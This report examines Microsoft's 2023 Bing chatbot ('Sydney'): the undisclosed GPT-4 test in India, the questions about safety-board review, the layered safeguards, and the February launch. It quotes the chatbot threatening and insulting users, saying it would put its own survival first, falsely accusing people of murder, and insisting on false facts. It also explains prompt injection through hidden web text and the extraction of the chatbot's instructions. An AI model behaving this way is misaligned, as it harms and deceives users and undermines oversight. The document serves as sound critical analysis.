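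The number of people in the test is also unpublished. Parakhin's "several markets" and the "small number of countries" in the press reports describe Sydney as a whole, including the years before GPT-4. Either a few hundred people or several million would fit those descriptions. The figure matters for judging the risk Microsoft took and its excuse about missed complaints, since a team can more easily overlook two forum users among millions than among hundreds.

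Madhyamam wrote that Indian users had used GPT-4 without knowing it. This is very likely true, since OpenAI had not announced the model, but it was also true of Americans who used the Bing preview in February 2023. The more important difference may be consent. Most people who used the preview had joined a waiting list for an experimental product. In India, Sydney answered "some Bing users", in The Verge's words, and it is unclear whether they had signed up for anything. Gupta knew it was an AI chatbot and knew a version of its code name, which the chatbot may have volunteered. This doesn't show whether Microsoft had labelled the chatbot a test or explained how to report a problem.

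Microsoft has not publicly named the person who approved the use of GPT-4 in India. Parakhin was responsible for Bing and knew about Sydney's trials abroad, but knowing about a trial that had run for a year does not mean he chose to change its model. The change could have been a routine experiment by engineers who had never heard of the DSB, or an executive's decision to proceed despite an objection from OpenAI. The New Yorker's claim about advice supports the second explanation. If the first is right, the people who needed to follow the DSB's rule did not know about it, and better internal communication at Microsoft would have solved much of the problem.

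### Whether a low-risk model excuses the missing review

One defence of the test is that GPT-4 posed little danger. The only known harm in India is that the chatbot was unpleasant to users, who could close the window. OpenAI released the model worldwide a few months later, and in June 2024 Platformer described the harms from large language models over the previous year as more funny than terrifying. Microsoft staff had also been red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI since late summer, so by November they had some reason to think it would not help anyone cause a catastrophe.

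Campbell answered that the precedent mattered, according to TechCrunch's report of her testimony. The DSB existed to handle models more powerful than GPT-4, and a procedure that people skip when a model seems harmless may not be in place when a model is dangerous.

A simple calculation shows why she has a point. Suppose that a company judges each new model for itself, skips the review whenever it thinks the model safe, and is right 95% of the time. Over ten models the chance of at least one mistake is

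1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Now suppose that every model goes to a review that catches half of the mistakes. The chance that a dangerous model slips through on any one occasion falls from 5% to 2.5%, and over ten models it is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

The review would have found nothing on most occasions, and each time a manager could have said afterwards that it was unnecessary. The figures are invented, and they assume that mistakes are independent and that a review never introduces errors. But the result doesn't depend on GPT-4 having been dangerous, so the model's good record is not an answer to Campbell.

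A stronger version of the defence is that if each small experiment needs a full review, teams will run fewer experiments and may come to see the review as an obstacle to get around. That is a good argument for exempting limited tests, but it does not cover what Microsoft did, because someone outside the team running the test has to agree to an exemption. Microsoft could have asked the DSB for one. No published account mentions such a request, and if OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft had reason to expect a refusal.

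The defence also leaves out problems other than danger that a review could have caught. A board that examined the Indian version might have asked who would read users' complaints, or how long a conversation the testers had tried, and both questions mattered in February 2023. It is uncertain whether the DSB would have asked them, since its published remit centred on a model's capabilities and Microsoft's separate product review was the more natural place for them.

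Campbell predicts that skipping one review makes the next easier to skip. This is consistent with what happened a year after the India test, when people at OpenAI disagreed over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the DSB's approval. But commercial pressure could have caused both episodes without the first leading to the second, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The effect of a precedent also depends on who knows about it. OpenAI staff who heard about the India test could have concluded that nothing happens when a partner bypasses the DSB. The public did not know that the test had used GPT-4, so it could not have pressed either company to enforce the rule before Microsoft launched the same model in the United States.

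## How Microsoft prepared the new Bing and decided to launch it

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, roughly half a year after its staff began testing GPT-4. The fullest account of the work in between is the safety paper that Microsoft first issued that month and updated in April. It describes the steps Microsoft took to find, measure and reduce possible harms, in more detail than the summary Microsoft later gave the UK government. The April version also covers changes made in the two months after the launch, so some of the safeguards it describes were not in place when Bing launched.

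### Finding and measuring failures

Microsoft and OpenAI began testing by red teaming the bare model together. The findings contributed to the model's further development and helped Microsoft plan its first safeguards.

Testing a model on its own shows how bad its output can get, but little about how it will behave inside a search engine. For example, the paper includes a sample request for a September anniversary trip within a three-hour flight of Heathrow. Without Bing, GPT-4 would answer from its training data. A tester might catch an invented flight time, but could not learn whether Bing would find good sources, whether the model would stick to them, or how the metaprompt would change its tone.

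Before the preview, a team from several disciplines therefore red teamed the whole product over "numerous rounds". A tester playing an ordinary user could have typed the trip request and checked the cities in the reply. Microsoft did not publish the number of testers, the length of their conversations or what they found. The length matters most, because the Sydney conversations that embarrassed the company a week later were long. Testers who start a new chat for every attempt will miss failures that appear only in long conversations.

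Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Microsoft expected millions of different conversations, so it automated part of the measurement. To test for harmful content, specialists wrote templates for conversations that might produce it. A second chatbot followed a template to play the user in a conversation with Bing. GPT-4 then read the transcripts and labelled the harmful ones, using guidelines Microsoft had adapted from those of expert linguists. Staff revised the guidelines until its labels showed "significant agreement" with human labels, then used GPT-4's labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content.

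This is a cheap way to check whether a new filter or a rewritten metaprompt has made a known problem worse. It cannot find a harm that nobody wrote a template for. Agreement with human labels is also less reassuring than it sounds when failures are rare. Suppose that 10,000 simulated conversations include 10 hostile ones, and that GPT-4 catches 90% of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The number it flags is

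0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 109

and only 9 of those are hostile, yet its labels match the human ones about 99% of the time. If a new safeguard halved the true number of hostile conversations to 5, the count would fall only from 109 to 104, which staff could easily put down to chance. The figures are invented, and good templates reduce the problem by making bad conversations more common in the test than in real life. But they do this only for the kinds of bad conversation that their writers had in mind.

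### One request through the safeguards

The remaining safeguards worked on real conversations, and the trip request shows what each one could do.

Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account to use the full chatbot. This discouraged abuse, because Microsoft could act against account holders who broke its code of conduct, and it let the company keep out child accounts. Signing in did not protect adults who followed the rules but whose chats went wrong.

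Classifiers then check the request for signs of violence, self-harm, hateful speech or illegal activity. They find none in a question about flights, and would find none in most opening messages of chats that later turned strange. Microsoft acknowledged that harmful content is hard to identify in a conversation because so much depends on context, but it did not explain whether its live filters examined whole conversations or single messages.

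The new Bing searches the web, and the model bases its reply on the results. This grounding is meant to address invented and outdated claims. In Microsoft's sample reply, one source supplies a list of weekend escapes within three hours of London: Bilbao, Copenhagen, Reykjavik and Stockholm. Another supplies Krakow, Florence and Lisbon as good places to visit in September. The reply is faithful to its sources but has two weaknesses that grounding cannot fix. First, a reply can accurately repeat a source that is wrong. Scheduled flights from Heathrow to Reykjavik, for example, usually take a little over three hours. Second, the source for Krakow, Florence and Lisbon is about September travel, not flight times, so the user cannot tell from the reply whether those cities qualify. The reply ends by suggesting that the user check direct flights, which leaves the most important part of the task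 to the user. A follow-up question about fares would depend on exact prices, which Microsoft had already found to be a weak spot.

The metaprompt is supposed to keep the reply polite, relevant and tied to the search results. It can influence the model but not force it to comply, so other text can counteract it. For example, a hotel could hide a sentence on its web page telling chatbots to recommend it above all others. If Bing retrieves the page, the model receives that sentence along with Microsoft's instructions and may follow it. Microsoft listed such attacks, known as prompt injection, among the things its red teams look for. Users can also try to override the metaprompt by arguing with the chatbot.

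Classifiers also check the finished reply and can withhold it. They would let the Reykjavik mistake through, because it is a polite sentence about travel. They could also let through a reply telling the couple that their marriage was a mistake, since it would contain no slurs, threats or illegal content.

Bing labeled its answers as AI-written and gave links for checking them. Both features were meant to keep users from relying too heavily on the answers, but the links helped only people who clicked them. Bing also suggested replies after each answer, which the user could send with one tap. Some of these led to useful explanations of how Bing uses AI. But they also encouraged longer chats, and Microsoft later found that very long sessions could produce answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or not in the tone it intended.

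As a last safeguard, users can report bad answers, and Microsoft's operations staff review the reports. This can stop a failure from recurring, but only after someone has encountered it and reported it to a person who knows how to handle the report. In India, the process had failed at this last step.

Several weak filters can together block most harmful requests. If the input filter, the metaprompt and the output filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But the misses are related when none of the filters targets a particular kind of problem. Hostility that built up slowly over a long chat was one of these problems, since Microsoft described no launch safeguard that checked a conversation as a whole.

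The first users had only some of the measures in the April paper:

| Measure | In place on 7 February 2023? |
|---|---|
| Red teaming of the model and the product | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Simulated conversations labelled by GPT-4 | Unclear; Microsoft called this the "updated" version of its tests |
| Grounding and source links | Yes; the launch announcement advertised the links |
| Metaprompt | Yes; a student extracted it the next day |
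| Classifiers | Probably; the announcement mentioned safeguards against harmful content but did not list them |
| Waiting list and sign-in | Yes |
| Limit on turns per session | No; Microsoft added it on 17 February |

### The preview and its purpose

On launch day, anyone could try sample queries at Bing.com and join a waiting list for the chatbot. Microsoft planned to expand the preview to millions of people within weeks. According to Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023), a manual for preview users, people needed an approved account and a test version of the Edge browser to use all the features. The guide also encouraged users to report bugs.

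Microsoft said it was starting with a limited preview to learn how people used and misused the chatbot, so that it could fix problems before a wider release. A preview also exposes fewer people to each failure, but it protects later users only if the company fixes the problems before letting more people in. Microsoft did not set a standard that Bing had to meet before the preview grew in either the launch announcement or the April paper. Fortune (2023) reported that the waiting time had fallen to almost nothing by mid-March.

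The queue also served a marketing purpose. Mollman (2023) noted in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* that people could move up the list by installing the Bing app. Microsoft would have had little reason to favour those people if it had chosen early users mainly for what it could learn from them.

Microsoft released the preview because it believed that some problems appear only with real users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued on launch day that a company cannot align AI with human preferences in a lab, O'Brien reported. Two weeks later Jordi Ribas, the head of search, wrote in Microsoft's account of how it built Bing that the company had already learned more from real users than in several months in the lab.

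That argument is persuasive about variety, because a few dozen testers and template writers cannot think of everything that a million people will type. It is less persuasive about the failure that mattered most, which involved long conversations, because those are easy to produce in a lab. A tester can hold one in an afternoon, and the simulated user in Microsoft's own test system could have held thousands if someone had set it to keep talking for 50 turns. Ribas's remark also counts against the lab work. If two weeks of public use taught Microsoft more than several months of testing, the tests may have been too narrow, though it is hard to tell from outside how much better they could have been.

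### Why Microsoft launched in February

Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to move quickly. Five days before the launch, its president, Brad Smith, wrote in the blog post *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that AI advances the company had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023. That belief would have made a year's delay unattractive.

OpenAI's ChatGPT then showed that the public wanted a chatbot. According to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of the release, while Microsoft was still adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others thought Microsoft could improve Bing by learning from how people used ChatGPT.

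Google was the larger target. Microsoft estimated that people made 10 billion searches a day and that half of them went unanswered. Bing was a distant second to Google, so a new kind of search engine gave it a rare chance to win users. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted Google to "come out and show that they can dance" and wanted people to know Microsoft had made it dance. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* argued that Microsoft had almost nothing to lose. AI answers probably cost more than ordinary search results, so if they became normal, they would reduce the profits of Google, which handled the most searches.

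The timing seemed to help Microsoft at first. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week, but a promotional demonstration included a factual error, and Google lost $100 billion in market value. Fortune (2023) credited Microsoft with being first to release a real, usable product. Microsoft's chief financial officer had scheduled an investor call for the afternoon of the launch. For about five weeks, Bing was also the only widely available product running GPT-4, and each week of delay would have shortened that lead.

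The evidence shows that delay would have been expensive, so Microsoft's reviewers were assessing a product that many of their colleagues badly wanted to release. It does not prove that the launch date was a commercial decision. No published document records how Microsoft chose the date, and companies usually have commercial reasons for a launch date whether or not the product is ready.

### The lesson of Tay

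Microsoft had had a chatbot launch fail before. In March 2016 it released Tay, which posted on Twitter in the style of a teenage girl. Some users sent it racist and sexist material, in part by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Tay began posting similar material itself. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay on a podcast three days after the Bing launch. Mollman reported him as saying the lesson was that Microsoft needed to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not that it should never try again. The company had since written principles for AI and built them into its work. Scott said there was less internal resistance than one might expect when OpenAI's breakthrough arrived, because his colleagues knew which procedures would let them launch with confidence. He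 also expected Bing to make mistakes.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society team in March 2023, a month after the Bing launch. Crampton said that a single team or discipline would not have met the company's objectives. Spreading the work across a company can bring it closer to the products, but it may also leave fewer people whose main job is to raise objections.

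Tay was also a misleading precedent. It failed because hostile users steered it, so the natural response was to defend the next chatbot against hostile users. Sign-in, filters for hateful content and adversarial red teaming all suit that threat. Sydney sometimes became hostile toward people who were merely curious or argumentative. Microsoft did test ordinary use, but it had built its procedures largely around failures like Tay's. Scott's account suggests that confidence in those procedures lowered resistance to the launch.

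### OpenAI's warning

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 June 2023, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. According to Dixit (2023), *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI's team had cautioned against the premature release of a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4. The Journal's sources added that this version had not received more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. TheWrap's summary of the article, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, dated the warning to earlier in 2023, so Microsoft probably received it only a few weeks before the launch.

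The warning matched what happened. "Bizarre" describes Sydney well, and further training on human ratings is the usual way to improve a chatbot's manner. But the report appeared four months after the failures, when OpenAI benefited from seeming to have foreseen them, and its sources may have remembered a general worry as a more precise one. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a slower Bing rollout, since ChatGPT competed with Bing. However, it depended on Microsoft for money and computing, so it had reason not to blame its partner in public. The report is credible about the general direction of OpenAI's advice but less reliable about how specific or forceful it was.

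Microsoft could probably have delayed the launch rather than release in February or shelve the product. OpenAI announced its own version of GPT-4 on 14 March after further testing and training. If Microsoft could have adopted that version, waiting for it might have delayed the launch by about five weeks. Bing would also have lost its head start, and the people deciding in January could not have been sure that OpenAI would finish on time.

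Some users had given a similar warning by then. A second person in the Indian support thread told Microsoft that he had used the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January, The Decoder reported. In one reply it told him, "You are human, and I am bot", after a string of similar contrasts that cast it as right and him as wrong. In Deepa Gupta's chat in November, the bot had dismissed a tweet by Elon Musk about his purchase of Twitter as a fake. This was a grounding failure as well as rudeness, because the chatbot rejected good evidence the user had given it.

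The Decoder concluded that Microsoft had known about these flaws and launched anyway, but Mikhail Parakhin's later admission suggests the Bing team had missed at least some of the complaints. OpenAI's warning is stronger evidence of what Microsoft's leaders knew, if it reached them. The Journal did not name the person at Microsoft who received it.

### Whether the DSB approved the launch

No published source settles this. The most direct statement came from Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw, who told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023 and that a predecessor of the DSB had reviewed and approved it. He also said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, which is a reason for caution about the rest of his statement.

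The word "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account to the UK government, which dates the joint DSB's processes to 2021. The joint DSB may have had a different name in early 2023, in which case Shaw was describing the required approval. Or he may have meant a committee inside Microsoft, where OpenAI would have had no vote.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in the same Times article. He said the DSB had learned of the Indian tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely and had done nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. If those reports were the Indian complaints, the DSB could have objected before February but did not. If they were the American newspaper stories, it learned of the tests too late to prevent the launch and could only have asked Microsoft to withdraw the product.

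The companies' own documents do not establish whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed Bing before launch. OpenAI called GPT-4 the DSB's "first eligible deployment". If OpenAI meant its own March release, Bing either did not require DSB review or launched before the review took place. The Bing Chat example in Microsoft's October 2023 document covers red teaming, metrics and safeguards but does not mention a DSB decision, and the April paper does not mention the DSB. These omissions are weak evidence that no review took place, because Microsoft wrote the example to illustrate risk management rather than to list approvals.

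OpenAI's warning does not rule out DSB approval either. Microsoft described the board's review as focused on safety and alignment, so erratic replies fell within its scope. Board members could still have judged the risk acceptable for a limited preview while other OpenAI staff were telling Microsoft that the chatbot was not ready. Neither company has published a dated record of the decision, which would show whether this happened.

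## The February 2023 launch and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft presented the new Bing to reporters in Redmond, Washington, on Tuesday 7 February 2023 and opened the waiting list the same day. At first the preview worked only on desktop computers. One question Microsoft suggested asking it was whether an Ikea loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Microsoft said in its announcement that the model built on ChatGPT but was "even faster, more accurate and more capable". More than a million people signed up within 48 hours, according to CNBC's *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*.

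Over the next ten days, testers first found factual errors in the chatbot's answers, then arguments, threats and declarations of love. On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

### Errors in the launch demonstration

At the event Yusuf Mehdi, who gave the demonstration for Microsoft, asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from the latest earnings report of Gap, a clothing company. Bing replied with a tidy list of figures and a comparison with Lululemon, a competitor. Several of the figures were wrong. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked them against the companies' own reports. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, and Willison (2023), in *Bing*, repeated some of what he found:

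| Item | Bing's answer | Company report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | Decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.4% (adjusted) |
| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Operating margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after paying its running costs. Gap's was 4.6% before the adjustment and 3.9% after it, and Bing's figure matched neither. Bing's most serious mistake was in the forecast, where it reported strong sales growth instead of the expected fall.

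Brereton published his analysis on Monday 13 February, six days after the event. He told CNBC that he had not set out to look for errors. In his post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023), he complained that everyone had noticed Google's one wrong answer but missed Bing's worse mistakes. Any astronomer could spot that Google's chatbot had credited the James Webb telescope with a discovery another telescope made in 2004, but to catch Bing's errors someone had to open two earnings reports and compare the numbers.

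Checking Bing's claims was hard enough that Brereton made a mistake himself. Bing had listed a 16-foot cord among the drawbacks of a pet vacuum cleaner, and he objected that the vacuum had no cord. Willison repeated the objection, then apologised to Bing when he learned that a corded version exists.

According to Gordon, CNN found that Bing also credited some answers to sources that did not contain the information. This undermined the source links, one of Microsoft's main safeguards. A user who saw a numbered reference but did not click on it would have trusted a wrong figure more than one with no reference.

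A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to correct them. That defence is reasonable for errors in a tester's conversation but weak for errors in the launch demonstration, because Microsoft picked the questions and the correct answers were in public documents. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week published on 15 February, that it planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about things like financial reports.

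Bing also gave invented answers outside the demonstration. On 8 February the Associated Press asked it for the most important sports news of the past 24 hours. Bing described a "thrilling" Super Bowl that the Philadelphia Eagles had won 31–28, with details of individual plays and the songs in the half-time show. The game did not take place until 12 February, and the Eagles lost.

### Arguments and threats, 12 to 15 February

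Within two days of the launch, users had obtained the chatbot's hidden instructions, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that they were real. By then the instructions and the code name Sydney were on the public web, where Bing could find them.

The first widely shared argument with Bing began on 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it was due on 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus that was "messing with the date".

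The user kept disagreeing, mostly politely, and Bing's replies became hostile. It called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Finally, it told the user to apologise, stop arguing or start again "with a better attitude". Bing normally offered suggested replies as buttons, and one of them here read "I admit that I was wrong". Willison's excerpts include about a dozen messages from the user, with the first reproach after the eighth, though he left out some of the conversation. He decided that the screenshots were probably genuine rather than a prank, because they resembled other people's and the user's posting history looked normal.

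Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, posted Bing Chat's hidden instructions on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched for his name, found his posts about the instructions and called him a potential threat. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, adding that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities.

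The exchange was very short, and von Hagen's question was probably its first message, since the hostile reply opened with a greeting. He had asked more than once, because the reply quoted in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* has different wording but the same tone. In *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, Tangermann pointed to another line in von Hagen's screenshots, where the chatbot wrote that it would probably put its own survival ahead of his. Von Hagen invited this kind of reply by asking Bing to weigh its rules against his safety, but a search engine should be able to answer a leading question without threatening the user.

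On 15 February Nathan Edwards, reviews editor at the technology site The Verge, posted a conversation in which the chatbot claimed to have spied on one of its developers at Microsoft, fallen in love with that person and then committed murder. Edwards had pressed it to say what it had done, and wrote that he had "pushed again" after the software removed an earlier answer. TIME also reported that the chatbot had told a journalist from The Verge that it watched Microsoft employees through their webcams. There was no evidence for the chatbot's claims.

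Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press technology reporter, had a long conversation with Bing the same day. The chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes and denied making them. It became defensive after only a few questions. The insults began when O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut it down, according to WFAE (2023), which carried National Public Radio's interview with him. The chatbot told him he had an ugly face and bad teeth. Fortune (2023) quoted it calling him "one of the most evil and worst people in history" and comparing him to Hitler. It also claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

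When the Associated Press asked the chatbot for comment the next day, it replied that it did not recall the conversation and that the account sounded "very extreme and unlikely". The model had no record of what it had written to O'Brien because this was a new session, so it could not have given a user an explanation or a reliable apology.

### Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, liked the new Bing at first. Next Big Idea Club quoted his announcement that he was making it his default search engine. On the evening of 14 February, he talked to it for two hours. The Times published the full transcript on 16 February, which makes this the best documented of the conversations. It also put the story on its front page.

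Roose began with ordinary questions, and the chatbot answered as a cheerful assistant. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that a person hides, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. It also wrote, "I want to be alive". When Roose asked about more extreme wishes, it described engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes.

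The chatbot then told Roose, unprompted, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It wrote that he was the first person who had listened to it and cared about it. According to Tom's Guide's *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end*, it went on in this way for about an hour. When Roose said that he was happily married and had just had a pleasant Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, it replied, "You just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner together."

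Roose then tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider. Then it returned to its earlier theme, writing "I just want to love you", as WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) recounted.

The virus and the nuclear codes got most of the attention, but Roose had asked a hypothetical question about dark wishes, and a program that continues text will tend to supply some. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the transcript to improvised theatre for this reason. The declarations of love are a clearer failure, because Roose had not asked for them, said they were unwelcome, and still received them after he changed the subject. The rake answer shows that the model could still do a search engine's job at that point, so the user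 could not tell which kind of reply would come next.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording on 16 February in which the chatbot wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you." The message then disappeared. Lazar, as quoted by My Modern Met, said the chatbot had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose. The published accounts do not give the length of the conversation before the threat.

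Edwards and O'Brien had also seen replies disappear after they had read them. The chatbot followed one deleted reply to O'Brien with a "fun fact" about the cereal mascot Cap'n Crunch. Microsoft's safety software had apparently flagged these replies as unacceptable, but it removed them only after they had appeared on the screen. The deletions destroyed much of the evidence, and Edwards started recording his screen only after losing a reply this way.

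### Kinds of failure

Press coverage tended to describe all of this as one problem, with "unhinged" as the usual word. The failures fall into at least five kinds, which differ most in how easily the user could recognise them:

| Kind | Examples | Could the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Gap's margin; the unplayed Super Bowl | Only by checking elsewhere |
| Insisting on false facts | The Avatar argument | Usually, because the user already knew the answer |
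| Threats and insults | Von Hagen, O'Brien, Lazar | Yes, though not always whether the threat was empty |
| Declarations of love | Roose | Yes |
| Claims of having acted | The webcams; the murder | Only with some knowledge of what the chatbot could do |

Some conversations contained several kinds. In Edwards's, the chatbot declared its love and made two claims to have acted. In the Avatar argument, it stated a false fact, insisted on it, and then insulted the user, all in one conversation. Dazed described a similar argument with a technology journalist about the history of his own high school, in which the chatbot told him he was making himself "look foolish and stubborn".

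The chatbot also made ordinary-sounding false claims about its own abilities. When one Reddit user asked whether it remembered their last conversation, it replied that it stored all its conversations and could recall them, then produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it wrote that it felt "sad and scared" and asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Pringle (2023) mentioned the sadness in the headline of *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. For customers, the false claim about stored conversations was the more practical problem, because someone might have relied on the chatbot to keep a record.

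The table also helps explain why the false facts attracted less attention than the hostility, even though they were probably more common. People will share a screenshot of a chatbot calling its user evil, but a wrong profit margin looks like a correct one, so a screenshot of it interests only people who have looked up the right figure.

### How typical the conversations were

In its 15 February review of the first week, Microsoft said it was testing Bing Chat with "a select set of people" in more than 169 countries, and that 71% of the feedback on AI-powered answers was a thumbs-up. It said strange replies came in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" and took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

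The 71% figure is weak evidence of how often conversations turned hostile. It covers only answers that people chose to rate, and Microsoft presented it as a measure of answers in general, not of long chats. If one conversation in 500 had turned hostile, the figure would hardly have changed. Nearly three in ten ratings were not positive, so there may also have been a good deal of ordinary dissatisfaction.

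Microsoft's claim about 15 questions fits Roose's conversation, and the company mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions". The claim does not fit von Hagen's conversation, which apparently went wrong at the first reply, or O'Brien's, which turned defensive after a handful of questions. The Avatar argument may also have gone wrong before the fifteenth message. Microsoft may have been right that most users would never see such replies, but its explanation would have misled a tester into expecting all short conversations to be safe.

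Later in February, Mehdi told National Public Radio that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" out of a million testers. The handful includes only the examples that reached Microsoft's attention, while the million includes everyone in the preview, most of whom presumably asked a few questions about travel or recipes and left. The useful comparison would be with the number of people who argued with the chatbot or asked it about itself, which Microsoft has not published.

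Screenshots mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that users hold 500,000 conversations, of which 1,000 turn hostile. People post 5% of the hostile ones online and only 0.1% of the others. That gives 50 hostile posts and 499 ordinary ones, so the hostile share of all posts is

50 / (50 + 499) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, when the true share of conversations is 0.2%. Anyone judging Bing from social media would greatly overestimate how often it turned hostile. But the 50 posts also represent 1,000 conversations, so anyone who counted the posts and took them for the whole problem would be too low by a factor of 20. The numbers are invented. The same two errors appear for any figures in which people are more likely to post hostile conversations than ordinary ones but still post only some of them.

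The first testers were also not typical users. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* described the people who had encountered the hostile persona as "a handful of journalists, researchers and business analysts". Of the six main exchanges, three involved journalists, one a philosopher and one a student who had already published the chatbot's instructions, all of whom had professional or personal reasons to probe it. Only the sixth, with Curious_Evolver, seems to have started with an ordinary search.

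That case is awkward for Microsoft, though, because asking where a film is showing is a very ordinary search. Several people also saw the same behaviour independently within a week, staff at National Public Radio had strange experiences of their own, and the earlier complaint from India was similar. The evidence suggests that hostile replies were rare across all conversations, but that anyone who disputed the chatbot's facts, rules or conduct could get one fairly easily. Some users were bound to do that, because the chatbot was often wrong.

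### Documented harm

The best-documented harm is distress. Roose said he could not sleep after his conversation. O'Brien said he was "deeply unsettled" even though he knew how the system worked. Both men are technology journalists and knew that the chatbot had no feelings or intentions, so people who knew less might have been more distressed. Microsoft did not report whether any were.

The chatbot also made false accusations against real people. O'Brien read its claim about a murder and knew it was false. Futurism described a potentially worse case, in which the chatbot called a journalist "a liar and a fraud" in a conversation with someone else. A reader who had never heard of the journalist might have believed it, though there is no evidence that anyone did, or that he lost work or standing.

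Testers also received wrong information and offensive material. Windows Central's *Bing AI's horrendous errors prove we still need to tread carefully* reported that in one case Bing produced a list of ethnic slurs. Nobody has shown that an investor traded on the wrong Gap figures from the demonstration, which was held for reporters.

No one has documented the chatbot carrying out a threat. It could search the web and write text, but it could not access webcams or hack anyone. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because its capabilities were so limited. Some testers wanted it to do more. Microsoft's review of the first week lists booking flights and sending email among the features users had requested, although the ability to send email would make a chatbot that writes "I can expose you" more dangerous. The company said it was collecting such ideas for possible inclusion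 in later releases.

The public record contains no systematic account. As with the India test, only Microsoft could have searched the conversations, so the lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Public reaction

Many people found the conversations funny. Willison wrote that he had been laughing at them all day and called "I have been a good Bing" T-shirt material. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, replied "Based AI" to the exchange with O'Brien. "Based" is slang praise for someone who ignores social expectations. Others wondered whether Sydney was conscious, an idea that Willison and most technology reporters rejected.

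Researchers mostly criticised Microsoft. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company cannot anticipate every conversation and that competitors may overtake a company that tries to. But he told National Public Radio that the launch was "not a responsible way to release a product" that would talk to so many people. He also thought Microsoft was disingenuous to treat the episode as a problem of tone, because the chatbot could defame people and suggest that users harm others.

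Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, was more alarmed. He told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot", because a system connected to the internet was threatening its users in ways that its makers did not understand. He warned that competing companies would build more capable systems of the same type, though he did not claim that Bing itself was a catastrophic danger. The episode supports his narrower point that developers could release such a system without being able to predict its behaviour. It is weaker evidence for his larger fear, since Sydney showed no ability to plan and forgot each conversation when it ended.

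Mehdi told National Public Radio that Microsoft did not regret the release. The company capped conversations on 17 February. It explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model", in a statement quoted in B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot*.

Almost all of this criticism concerned Microsoft's haste. The model's name was still secret, so critics did not know that Microsoft had released OpenAI's most powerful model before OpenAI had, and they had little reason to ask whether OpenAI had agreed to the release.

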